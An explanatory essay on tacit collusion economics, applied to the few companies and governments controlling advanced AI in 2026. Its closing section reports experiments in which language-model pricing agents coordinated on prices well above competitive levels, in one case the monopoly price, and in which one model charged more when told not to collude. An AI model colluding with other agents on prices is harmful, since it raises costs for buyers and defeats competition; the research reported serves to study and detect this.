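# Conditions for tacit collusion among a few dominant AI-controlling actors

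## Tacit collusion and the actors that control advanced AI

Economists use the term tacit collusion when rivals hold back without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. The idea comes from the study of oligopoly, which Petit's *The “Oligopoly Problem” in EU Competition Law* defines as a market with a few sellers. Advanced artificial intelligence fits that description in late 2026. A handful of companies train the leading models, a few more supply the chips and data centres, and two governments can help or hinder all of them. Whether these actors compete hard or hold back affects what people pay for AI and how fast it advances. It may also affect how well ordinary people live if machines take over most paid work.

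Petit recounts how economists slowly developed the idea of tacit collusion. Antoine Augustin Cournot calculated in 1838 that a few sellers would charge more than their costs, and Joseph Bertrand reached the opposite result in 1883. In 1929 Edward Chamberlin argued that two sellers who thought carefully would arrive at the monopoly price without any agreement, since each could see that cutting its price would only lead the rival to do the same. Joe Bain and other economists of the Harvard School later found unusually high profits in concentrated industries and treated concentration itself as the problem. George Stigler, of the Chicago School, objected that colluding sellers must catch one another's secret price cuts, and that this is hard. Game theorists in the 1970s partly supported Chamberlin by showing that rivals can keep prices high if they meet repeatedly with no known end, but will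 compete if they meet only once. A short list of AI companies is therefore weak evidence of collusion on its own.

### Two petrol stations

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each buys petrol at $1.00 a litre and sells 5,000 litres a day at $1.20, for a daily profit of $1,000. If one station cuts its price to $1.19, the other's customers switch to it and it earns at nearly twice the usual rate. But the rival can see the new price from its own forecourt. If it matches the cut within an hour, the first station has gained less than $40 (with sales spread evenly over the day) and then earns only $950 a day, so within a day the cut has lost it money.

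Each manager can work this out without calling the other. If both leave their signs at $1.20 for this reason, they are colluding tacitly. The cut to $1.19 would be a defection, which means that one actor abandons the shared restraint for its own gain. If the managers call each other and settle on $1.20, they are colluding explicitly, because they hold back under an agreement they reached by communicating.

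Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, discuss an example with two petrol stations and stress how favourable it is to tacit coordination, since both prices are visible and either can change at once. But real stations can offer regular customers a loyalty rebate that the rival never sees. Several prices may also be more profitable than the competitive one, and two managers who never speak may not settle on the same one. Green and colleagues think that coordination with no prior communication works only in rare circumstances. They point to Canada, where the Competition Bureau found evidence that petrol retailers had phoned one another to agree on prices and on the timing of increases. Some of the accused pleaded guilty. The Canadian stations may have kept prices up tacitly before the calls began, but they apparently had to communicate directly to raise them further.

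### Where the law draws the line

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Each of those terms implies people acting together, so a court looks for an agreement. Lawyers and economists label the possibilities differently, and Green and colleagues offer one way to match the vocabularies:

| When the rivals communicate | Economists' term | Lawyers' term |
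|---|---|---|
| While the arrangement is running | Explicit collusion | Explicit collusion |
| Only to set it up | Explicit collusion | Tacit agreement |
| Never | Tacit collusion | Tacit coordination |

The middle row is contested because legal scholars disagree about what a "tacit agreement" is, and judges have wide discretion over how much contact turns parallel behaviour into a conspiracy. The bottom row is much more settled. Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007) describes how the U.S. Supreme Court hinted in two early cases that parallel conduct alone might prove a conspiracy, but held in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954) that parallel action does not violate Section 1 even when each firm knows how the others are likely to respond. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the Court described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself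 unlawful".

*Brooke Group* also shows how hard tacit collusion is to prove. The cigarette maker Liggett claimed that a larger rival had sold generic cigarettes below cost to pressure it into raising its own prices. From 1986 to 1989, list prices rose twice a year, by similar amounts for generic and branded cigarettes. The U.S. Supreme Court still refused to infer coordination, because coupons, giveaways and rebates had lowered what smokers paid.

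Since 2007, such claims have often failed earlier. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the justices ruled 7–2 that a complaint that alleges parallel conduct and merely asserts a conspiracy cannot survive a motion to dismiss, according to Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*. Claims that get further often settle, as *Tacit Agreement Under Sherman Act Section 1* (2017) notes, so judges and juries seldom try the facts.

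European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions and concerted practices, according to the summary of the European Commission's (2023) guidelines. The term "concerted practices" extends the article to looser forms of contact. Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's Guidance on Information Exchange* explains that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, but may not have direct or indirect contact with them that undermines its independence.

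Competition authorities can act sooner when firms want to merge, because they can then consider whether the merger would make coordination easier. For example, the National Law Review reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recently challenged the sale of Giant Eagle's fuel outlets to a rival chain, ACT, and alleged that in 35 local markets the two routinely monitored each other's prices and used them to set their own. The complaint was about lost head-to-head competition, and the monitoring it describes is lawful.

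Tacit collusion leaves few court records, so estimates of how common it is must rely mostly on price data, experiments and documents from past cartels. For AI companies, they must rely on a public record that covers only a few years.

### The conditions economists look for

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, examines the features of an industry that help or hinder tacit collusion. Five of them matter most here.

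- Few players: each keeps a larger share of the joint profit and has less to gain by taking the others' customers.
- Repeated dealings: rivals who will soon meet again can answer a defection quickly.
- Observable conduct: nobody can answer a price cut that nobody has noticed.
- Similar players: firms with like costs and products find it easier to settle on the same terms, and none of them can shrug off a price war.
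- Barriers to entry: without them, newcomers arrive to take the extra profit that restraint creates.

Ivaldi and colleagues regard collusion as unlikely if entry is easy, firms seldom interact, or innovation drives the market, even if the other conditions favour it. Innovation matters because a firm that expects a breakthrough to overturn the industry cares less about a later price war. Judged on innovation, advanced AI looks poorly suited to collusion. Even in a favourable industry, the analysis shows only that collusion could last, because hard competition is also a possible outcome of the same game. The FTC's *1999 mini roundtable on oligopoly* (1999) describes a tension between firms' collective incentive to collude and their strong private incentives to deviate.

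### The actors in late 2026

A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the highest capability then available. Counts of these firms vary. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard from November, calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic, with annualised revenue of $81 billion, and OpenAI, with about $70 billion. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions. *四位掌权者，四种命运*, published in August by the Chinese outlet TMTPost, lists four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with SpaceX. Meta also belongs on the list, since Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places it, along with OpenAI and Google, below the top-ranked public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and above the best Chinese one. Together, these sources put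 five American companies at or near the frontier, with Anthropic and OpenAI some way ahead in public perception.

The Chinese developers are more numerous and, for now, further behind. Gul describes a changing group of dozens; DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are among the best known. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. It adds that the lag, which one September estimate put at three to six months, could grow to nine. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters so others can run the model. These developers may belong to the competitive fringe, the smaller or later suppliers outside a coordinating group who limit what the group can charge.

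All of these developers need computing power, and a few companies sell most of it. Nvidia is a major supplier of AI chips. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes how Nvidia's largest customers have been building alternatives: Google now sells its own TPU chips to nearly 100 outside customers, and Microsoft has put its Maia 200 chip into production. Nvidia has moved towards software, agreeing to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, for $12.93 billion. Amazon, a large cloud provider, has released its own open-weight model. Some suppliers are therefore also rivals, most of all Google, which trains frontier models, designs chips, rents out computing power and supplies the models on which Apple is basing its AI features.

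The remaining actors are the US and Chinese governments. The US government decides who may use American chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that lend computing capacity to Chinese entities, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the White House also has a plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. China has many domestic developers and a weaker alternative to American chips in Huawei's Ascend, which DeepSeek is adopting. Governments can hold back from competing with each other much as firms can, but competition law hardly applies to them when they do. Article 101 binds businesses, and no authority can fine two states for limiting competition between themselves.

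### Four things to hold back on

In the textbook case of tacit collusion, firms avoid undercutting each other on price. AI developers would do this with the monthly fees they charge subscribers and the largely usage-based prices they charge business customers. The latest evidence points towards competition. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, relaying *The Economist*, reports that OpenAI's business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, helped by discounts meant to make its products more attractive than Anthropic's.

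Restraint on quality is harder to see. Developers could keep prices level and offer weaker models, tighter usage limits or slower answers. Tacit coordination on quality is difficult because rivals may not agree on what counts as a breach. Ivaldi and colleagues raise this doubt about markets with differentiated products, asking whether the unspoken understanding rules out only price cuts or better products as well.

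Pacing means deliberately slowing the work of making AI systems more capable so that safety work can keep up. In August 2026 Siegler compared the mood at the frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, with the cars slowing and nobody overtaking, though no formal agreement required it. Product launches soon picked up, however. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, out of 44 for the year. Launches are a rough guide to pacing, since a company can release finished models while it slows the training of the next ones, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Ivaldi and colleagues judged collusion on research and development "very unlikely", largely because rivals cannot easily monitor each other's research and its results are uncertain and arrive late.

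Besides what they sell, the actors offer the public free access to AI, which most users have today according to Parekh. They could come to offer a share of the profits, public services or a say in how the systems are used. A government's offer includes taxes, transfers and rights. Restraint would mean that each actor offers no more than the others do.

Restraint on prices and restraint on development affect people differently. Buyers lose when sellers keep prices high, but the public may gain when developers slow down, if the slower pace prevents accidents or leaves time to fix dangerous systems. The public also waits longer for the technology's benefits. The two kinds of restraint can occur together, because a developer that expects no better rival model next month has less reason to cut the price of its current one. In the US, the FTC lists R&D plans and capacity, along with prices, among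 the topics that may draw antitrust scrutiny when competitors discuss them. Companies that slowed down without discussing it would run much less legal risk, but they would also find it harder to know whether the others had slowed.

### Rivalry as a protection

Powerful people and institutions need the work that most adults do. Employers bid for it, workers can withhold it, and governments tax it. If machines come to do the work more cheaply, many people could find that their labour no longer earns a wage. They would still have other leverage, such as the vote where votes count, and they might gain from rivalry among those who control the machines. A company that wants users, or a government that wants to look better than its rival, may offer people more than it otherwise would. Tacit collusion over what to offer would remove that protection, and with no agreement to point to, people would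 have little remedy under Section 1 or Article 101.

An obvious weakness of the argument is that rivalry helps only people who have something the rivals want. A price war between two petrol stations, for example, does nothing for a person who cannot afford a litre. Citizens without earnings would therefore have to matter to these actors in some other way, perhaps as voters, as an audience, or as a crowd that could make trouble.

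## How repeated play and the threat of retaliation make rivals hold back

The petrol station that cuts its price gains for an hour and loses from then on. Economists weigh such gains against later losses, for any number of firms, using the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R, δ equals 1/(1 + R), so at 20 per cent a year a dollar of next year's profit is worth about 83 cents now.

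### The basic condition

Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same cost and together earn a profit of π per period as long as they all keep the price high. Ivaldi and colleagues compare the two options each firm has.

- If it holds back, it earns π/n in every period. That stream is worth π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) today, which adds up to π/[n(1 − δ)].
- If it defects, it undercuts the others slightly, takes the whole market and earns almost π once. The others then drop their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything afterwards.

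Restraint pays at least as well as defection if 1/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which restraint is worthwhile for a firm. It is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. These correspond to maximum interest rates per period of 100 per cent, 33 per cent and 11 per cent. The threshold rises with n because each firm's share shrinks, and a firm with less than an equal share is even more tempted to defect. The profit π drops out of the condition, so market size alone makes no difference.

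All this assumes that the rivals would retaliate even though a price war hurts them too. James Friedman addressed this problem in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) describe his solution, in which all the players respond to any defection by permanently playing as they would if they met only once. For the firms above, that means charging a price equal to cost. A firm that then charged more would sell nothing, and one that charged less would lose money on every sale. No firm gains by changing its price on its own, so the threat is credible without a contract or a court to back it.

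Firms can also punish more harshly. Ivaldi and colleagues mention *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, a European case about shipping companies that allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete with one targeted firm. Such measures cost the punishers money, so they need a further reason to carry them out. In one strategy that Fudenberg and Maskin discuss, players punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on.

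Restraint breaks down if everyone knows which period is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that period, so everyone defects in it. Since that defection is certain, players have no reason to hold back in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin add that people in experiments often cooperate anyway when the game is long. One explanation is that each player thinks there is a small chance the other would retaliate even at a loss, and that a player may gain from maintaining that reputation.

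### Delay, growth and the chance that the market ends

Three changes bring the condition closer to a real industry. The table gives the critical discount factor for each change on its own.

| | Two firms | Four firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Rivals respond after four periods | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Market grows 10% per period | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10% chance per period that the market ends | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

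If rivals take T periods to notice a defection and respond, the defector keeps the whole profit throughout, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare instead uses δ for the discounting over the whole delay, from the moment someone cheats to the moment the others start to punish. Ten firms that need a year to respond can hold back only if they discount the future at less than about 11 per cent a year, but if they respond within a day, they could hold back at almost any rate.

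Buyers can make collusion harder by placing larger, less frequent orders. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among its suppliers. Each contract was worth more, so undercutting was more profitable, and the next contract was further off, so any retaliation would come later. They give daily spot markets as an example of the opposite, frequent dealing. AI developers could respond to a cut in a published subscription fee within days, but they would be much slower to respond to a rival that had secretly sped up its research. A multi-year contract with a large customer would resemble the vaccine orders.

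Market growth, by contrast, favours restraint. If the market grows at a rate g per period, future profits count for more relative to today's, and δ(1 + g) replaces δ. If δ(1 + g) reached 1, the sum of future profits would be infinite and restraint would beat any one-off gain, although no market grows that fast for ever. OpenAI's business revenue recently doubled, which suggests that g could be large in AI. But g is the growth of the whole market, and OpenAI may have won some of that revenue from rivals by offering discounts.

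Ivaldi and colleagues note that courts and the European Commission have often taken market growth as a sign that collusion is harder. The formula implies that growth makes collusion easier, but they point out that it holds the number of firms fixed, while a growing market tends to attract new ones. Where barriers to entry are high, growth may well help rivals hold back.

The last row of the table covers markets that may end. If a market has a chance h of ending each period, δ(1 − h) replaces δ, because firms earn future profits only if the market still exists. Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Analysis of supergames* makes the same adjustment. Because δ is always below 1, firms cannot sustain restraint once h reaches 1/n, however patient they are. That limit is 50 per cent per period for two firms, 25 per cent for four and 10 per cent for ten.

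All three effects operate at once in a fast-growing, fast-changing industry. Growth and the risk of an ending cancel out when (1 + g)(1 − h) = 1, so growth of 25 per cent a year makes up for a 20 per cent annual chance that the market ends. Suppose that four developers discount the future at 20 per cent a year, and that each quarter their market grows by 10 per cent and has a 15 per cent chance of ending. The adjusted discount factor is then about 0.89 a quarter. If rivals respond to a defection after two quarters, the factor over that delay is 0.89², or about 0.80, which is above the 0.75 that four developers need, so restraint can hold. If they take three quarters, the factor falls to 0.71 and restraint fails. Ten developers in the same position could not hold back even if they responded after one quarter.

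Under these assumptions, ordinary impatience matters little, since a discount rate of 20 per cent a year is less than 5 per cent a quarter. Whether rivals hold back depends on how soon they would notice a defection and how likely they think the market is to be overturned.

### Why innovation weakens restraint

In most industries, firms are more likely to lose their market to a much better product than to fading demand. Ivaldi and colleagues model two firms that face a probability ρ in each period that one of them makes a drastic innovation and drives the other out. Restraint then requires δ(1 − ρ) ≥ 1/2, so a ρ of 0.2 raises the critical discount factor δ from 0.5 to 0.625. The same condition holds if an outsider innovates and displaces both firms. In either case the firms expect to share the market for a shorter time, so they have less to lose from a price war.

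The innovator's reward does not appear in the condition. In the model, a firm that has cut its prices is just as likely to make the discovery as one that has held back, so the reward adds equally to both sides and cancels. This assumption is reasonable for restraint on prices but fails for restraint on research, where a defector speeds up its work to improve its chances of making the discovery first and perhaps gaining a permanent lead.

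For AI, the value of ρ depends largely on what counts as drastic. None of this year's model launches has driven Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta out of the market. A launch that puts one developer ahead for a few months clearly doesn't count as an innovation in the theoretical model, and if ρ covers only events that remove a rival, it has been low so far. But firms act on the ρ they expect, and some developers may believe a decisive breakthrough is only a year or two away.

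### Secret price cuts

The argument so far assumes that rivals eventually discover any defection. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, dropped that assumption and asked how sellers who want to collude could police one another. His firms had already agreed on a price, but firms that hold back without an agreement face the same problem and cannot ask to see one another's accounts.

Stigler's first result is that a seller's secret discounts are more likely to be discovered when more customers receive them. If a rival has a probability p of hearing about any one discount, the chance that it hears of at least one among n customers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 per cent, a seller that gives the discount to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of discovery, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain. Sellers should therefore keep to the high price with small buyers, since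 gaining much business from them takes many discounts, and secretly cut prices for a few large ones. If AI developers follow this pattern, they will hold back from cutting prices for individual subscribers before they do so for large companies.

When nobody reports a rival's discount, a seller has to infer it from the customers it loses. Some customers leave for other reasons, so the evidence is statistical. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to playing dice against someone who may be cheating. A player who expects to lose about 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 in 1,000 will conclude that the die is loaded.

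Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take from one rival before the rival had grounds for suspicion. With three sellers, 20 regular buyers and a 95 per cent chance that each buyer returns to its usual supplier, the price-cutter could gain about 11 per cent of its normal sales. With 400 buyers the figure falls to about 2 per cent, because chance departures average out. If only 80 per cent of the 20 buyers normally return, the figure rises to 19 per cent. Loyal customers make collusion easier to police. Governments that open sealed bids in public do too, since every bidder learns what the others offered. Stigler expected collusion to be severely limited in construction, where the important buyers change all the time.

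He considered fixed market shares the most effective remedy, because a firm gains nothing from a secret discount if it cannot keep the extra sales. But this may require payments between the firms, and it leaves traces in their output records.

### Price wars that nobody provoked

Stigler left open what firms should do when they suspect a defection but cannot be sure of it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that enforce their own collusion while demand is uncertain. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that these firms see the market price but not how much each rival sells, whereas Stigler's sellers know one another's quantities but not their prices.

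Ivaldi and colleagues explain the idea with a simpler version by Jean Tirole. Two firms see only their own prices and sales, and in some periods demand vanishes by chance. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If it always assumed that demand had vanished, the rival could undercut it every time without being punished. The firms therefore have to start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, even though, as long as both hold back, the cause is always a chance loss of demand. Both also benefit from ending the war as soon as it has lasted long enough to deter cheating.

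The more often demand fails, the longer the war must last to deter defection. With a discount factor of 0.9, two periods are enough if demand fails 10 per cent of the time, but four are needed at 30 per cent and eight at 40 per cent. Above about 44 per cent, even a permanent war would not deter a defector. Noisy information therefore makes restraint less profitable even when demand fails rarely enough for restraint to remain possible.

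Occasional price wars are part of how firms in such an industry collude, so a price war does not show that they had been competing all along. A developer that loses several business customers in one quarter may suspect that a rival has offered a secret discount, but the customers may prefer another model or have less work for any model. The more such explanations there are, the more often developers would have to fight price wars when no rival had secretly cut prices.

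### The temptation in a boom

In Tirole's version, price wars break out when demand is low. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, argued that restraint is weakest when demand is high. In their model, all firms see the level of demand before they set prices. A firm that undercuts its rivals in a boom captures an unusually large market, and the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be back to normal.

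Ivaldi and colleagues give a two-firm example in which demand is above or below its average by a fraction ε with equal probability. The critical discount factor is (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 0.6 if demand swings 50 per cent either way. Less patient firms can still show some restraint. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, they avoid a price war by lowering the price in good times just enough that undercutting it no longer pays. Collusion is harder to sustain when firms expect a slump, because any punishment would come when profits are low. Ivaldi and colleagues find it hardest to sustain when demand is still high but has begun to decline.

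Rotemberg and Saloner disputed the prevailing view among industrial economists that price wars come in recessions. They cited American railways in the 1880s and the car industry in the 1950s, where price wars took place when demand was high. They also found, to their surprise, that cement prices tended to fall when the economy grew, although others had cited cement as an industry whose cartel kept breaking up in recessions. They conceded that recessions could cause price wars in some models, so the question is empirical, and the answer may differ between industries.

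Steady growth encourages restraint and a boom weakens it, even though the two can look alike at the time. Developers that see the demand of 2026 as an early stage of a much larger market have a reason to protect future profits, whereas those that see it as a peak have a reason to take what they can now.

### Many possible outcomes

A high discount factor makes restraint possible without making it likely. In these games an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, and patient players usually have many of them. The best-known statement of this is the folk theorem. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin prove that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the least it can guarantee itself and both are patient enough. With more players, the result needs only an additional technical condition. These outcomes include both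 the monopoly price and a price slightly above cost. Rotemberg and Saloner observe that charging a price equal to cost in every period is also always an equilibrium. They choose to study the equilibrium that is best for the firms, but the theory does not imply that real firms will reach it.

Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, sees a serious weakness in the theory of repeated games. Game theorists assume that the players share an understanding of how everyone will behave and then check whether anyone would depart from it. He argues that the harder question is how firms reach that understanding without talking, which the theory does little to explain. As a result, economists who rely on repeated games find that firms could sustain collusion even in markets with many sellers, where few people would expect it.

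Farrell illustrates the difficulty with two firms that both want to hold back. One treats any price below $100 as cheating, and the other any price below $101. The first charges $100 and the second retaliates, so a price war begins although neither meant to cheat. He compares such strategies to mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, because the threat is powerful but a misunderstanding can set it off. AI developers could similarly misread one another's discounts or speed of research.

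Experiments partly support the condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, players cooperated less as they gained experience, until few cooperated at all. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and found cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium. The condition is therefore more useful for ruling out restraint than for predicting it.

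High prices can also persist when no firm intends to punish another. Farrell revives the lawyer Donald Turner's 1962 argument, in which rivals respond to a price cut simply to win back some of the customers they are losing. Suppose one of three equal firms cuts its price by enough to double its sales, and each rival then cuts its own by enough to regain half of what it would have lost. The first firm loses a quarter of its expected gain. With 100 equal firms, it would lose only about half of one per cent, because each rival loses so little and takes so little back.

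## How many players can coordinate without an agreement

According to the formula δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, any number of firms can avoid undercutting each other if they are patient enough. But the formula assumes that they all know which price to keep. To test how many firms can settle on a price without talking, economists have paid volunteers to run imaginary firms.

### Two, three and four sellers in the laboratory

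In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) pooled 19 studies from 1963 to 2003 in which two to five identical sellers repeatedly chose how much to produce without communicating. They compared each group's output with what self-interested sellers would produce if they met only once, as Davies and Olczak (2008) recount in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*. Lower output raises the price, so a shortfall indicates collusion. On average, only pairs fell short. Huck and his co-authors then ran their own experiments under uniform rules. Pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three came close to the competitive output, and groups of four or more never colluded.

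These results left some doubt about whether three sellers differ from four. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a new meta-analysis with two experiments on 368 participants. It found that collusion fell from two sellers to three and again from three to four. The drop from three to four appeared whether or not the sellers were alike, and whether they chose prices or quantities.

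### What talking adds

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) measured how much sellers gain from being able to talk. They put 168 students at the University of Exeter into markets of two, four, six or eight sellers. In each period, 300 simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, at any price up to 100. Production cost nothing, and sellers who tied for the lowest price shared the customers. In the main version, the students first played without contact, then played a second phase in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each period.

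Each phase lasted at least 20 periods and then continued with a probability of 5/6 after every period, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. The table compares the critical discount factor for each group size with the average selling prices.

| Sellers | Critical discount factor | Price without talking | Price with talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
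| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

According to the formula, four sellers were patient enough to keep prices up, but without talking they sold at close to cost. This supports Farrell's complaint that the theory does little to explain how firms reach a shared understanding. Eight sellers should have been unable to keep prices up, but when they could talk they charged slightly more than two sellers who couldn't talk. This may have been temporary, since prices drifted down in all the markets where sellers could talk, and the decline was statistically clear only with eight sellers.

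Prices rose in all 24 of these markets when the sellers began talking. They rose most with four sellers, by about 75, compared with 43 for two and 54 for eight. Fonseca and Normann conclude that medium-sized groups have the most to gain from a cartel, but the evidence is weak because there were only six markets of each size. Talking also rarely restored a high price after collusion broke down. Once the price had dropped below 99, a pair had a 19 per cent chance of returning to 100 in the next period, and a group of eight had a 1 per cent chance.

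In another six markets, four sellers played the two phases in reverse order, talking first. After the experimenters cut off the messages, they still sold at an average of 67, compared with 6 for the groups that had never talked. Practice does not explain the difference, because four sellers who played both phases without messages averaged less than 6 in the second. A group can therefore talk, stop, and keep its prices high without any ongoing contact for an investigator to find. If the same holds outside the laboratory, whether AI developers have ever talked matters more than whether they are talking now.

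### Suspected collusion and prosecuted cartels

Because tacit collusion produces no convictions to count, Davies and Olczak studied the European Commission's merger decisions, which show in which markets the Commission expects the firms left after a merger to coordinate.

In *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (2007), Davies, Olczak and Coles identified 62 European Commission merger reports, out of more than 2,400 from 1990 to 2004, that seriously discussed coordination. The Commission intervened in 25 of these mergers, which covered 222 markets. It expected coordination in 29 markets and a single dominant firm in 89, and it left the other 104 alone. In most of the 29, two firms of similar size made most of the sales. A statistical model using only the two largest firms' market shares reproduced 79 per cent of the decisions. If the leader has 55 per cent of the market, the model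 predicts that the Commission will object to coordination when the second firm has more than 37 per cent, and to dominance when it has less.

In a sample of 41 prosecuted European cartels from 1990 to 2006, Davies and Olczak found an average of six members and a median of five, often of very unequal size. Based on the cartels' market shares, the model would have predicted tacit coordination after a merger for only five of them, and no objection of any kind for 25.

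The obvious explanation is that firms talk when there are too many of them to coordinate without talking. Two similar rivals may get most of what they want by watching each other, so they have little reason to risk a fine. Five or six rivals cannot, so some of them take the risk. The Exeter results fit this account. Fonseca and Normann calculate that if a cartel faced an expected fine equivalent to 50 on their price scale, sellers in four-seller markets would be the most likely to find talking worthwhile.

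Neither set of cases is a random sample, though. Undetected cartels are missing, and small cartels may be easier to hide. The merger decisions record what officials believed, and officials who had read the standard theory would look for coordination between two similar firms. Officials have since become more reluctant to allege coordination at all. From May 2004 to mid-2007, the Commission cited possible coordination in only two of 274 comparable markets. Davies and Olczak also warn that experiments cannot reproduce the trust that real firms build over years. Three or four companies whose managers have known each other for a decade may therefore coordinate better than the students in the experiments.

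Even so, the two kinds of evidence agree fairly well. Without any contact, two firms have a reasonable chance of coordinating, three have a smaller chance, and larger groups usually fail.

### When language models set the prices

These limits come from studies of people, but firms have begun to let AI systems set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which every seller was a copy of the same open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. Each copy, or agent, saw its own past prices, sales and profits, as well as its rivals' past prices. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without explaining how demand worked or suggesting that it cooperate. Each unit cost the seller $1. Two competing sellers would charge $1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge $1.92.

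The researchers ran each market ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods if they never did.

| Agents | Periods until prices settled | Average price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
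| 5 | Never | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The fourth column gives the results as Keppo and colleagues present them, with $1.47 as the benchmark for every group. That is the competitive price for two sellers, and additional sellers lower it. The last column uses the competitive prices from their demand formula, which are about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The five agents never settled on a common price, but they were still charging well above the five-seller competitive price when the experiment stopped. The three agents settled on exactly the price that a single owner of all three products would charge.

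Adding sellers weakened coordination among the agents only from the fourth seller on, whereas among people the third already made a difference. The comparison is rough because the cheapest seller in the Exeter markets took every customer, which made undercutting very tempting, while a small price cut in the agents' markets won over only some of the customers.

Keppo and colleagues also tested agents that differed from one another. When they paired a patient agent with one instructed to care only about the current period, prices settled 10 per cent above the competitive level instead of 22 per cent. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the figure was 7 per cent. Coordination weakened in both cases but did not disappear. It failed when the language model faced a Q-learning program, a much simpler kind of software that learns prices by trial and error. The program did not respond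 to attempts to steady the price, and prices never settled. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led and a smaller version of it followed, at prices 21 per cent above the competitive level.

Coordination between more capable models may be harder to disrupt. In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57 per cent above the competitive price. This premium was still 36 per cent when patient and impatient agents were mixed, and 42 per cent when agents had unequal data. Proportionally, these differences between agents reduced the premium far less than they had with DeepSeek's model. However, each test was run only five times.

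A position paper, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), draws a more alarming conclusion from similar experiments. Two copies of a small DeepSeek model started near the competitive price of $1.47 and averaged $1.67 over 300 periods. When instructed to avoid collusion, they charged even more, $1.90, and earned less than before, because the instruction seems to have confused them.

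Other models followed such instructions better. The position paper reports that GPT-5.4 did, and when Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, the price fell to $1.04, barely above cost. A sentence in the instructions may therefore be enough to stop a capable model from colluding. But the company writing the instructions profits from high prices, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had included that sentence.

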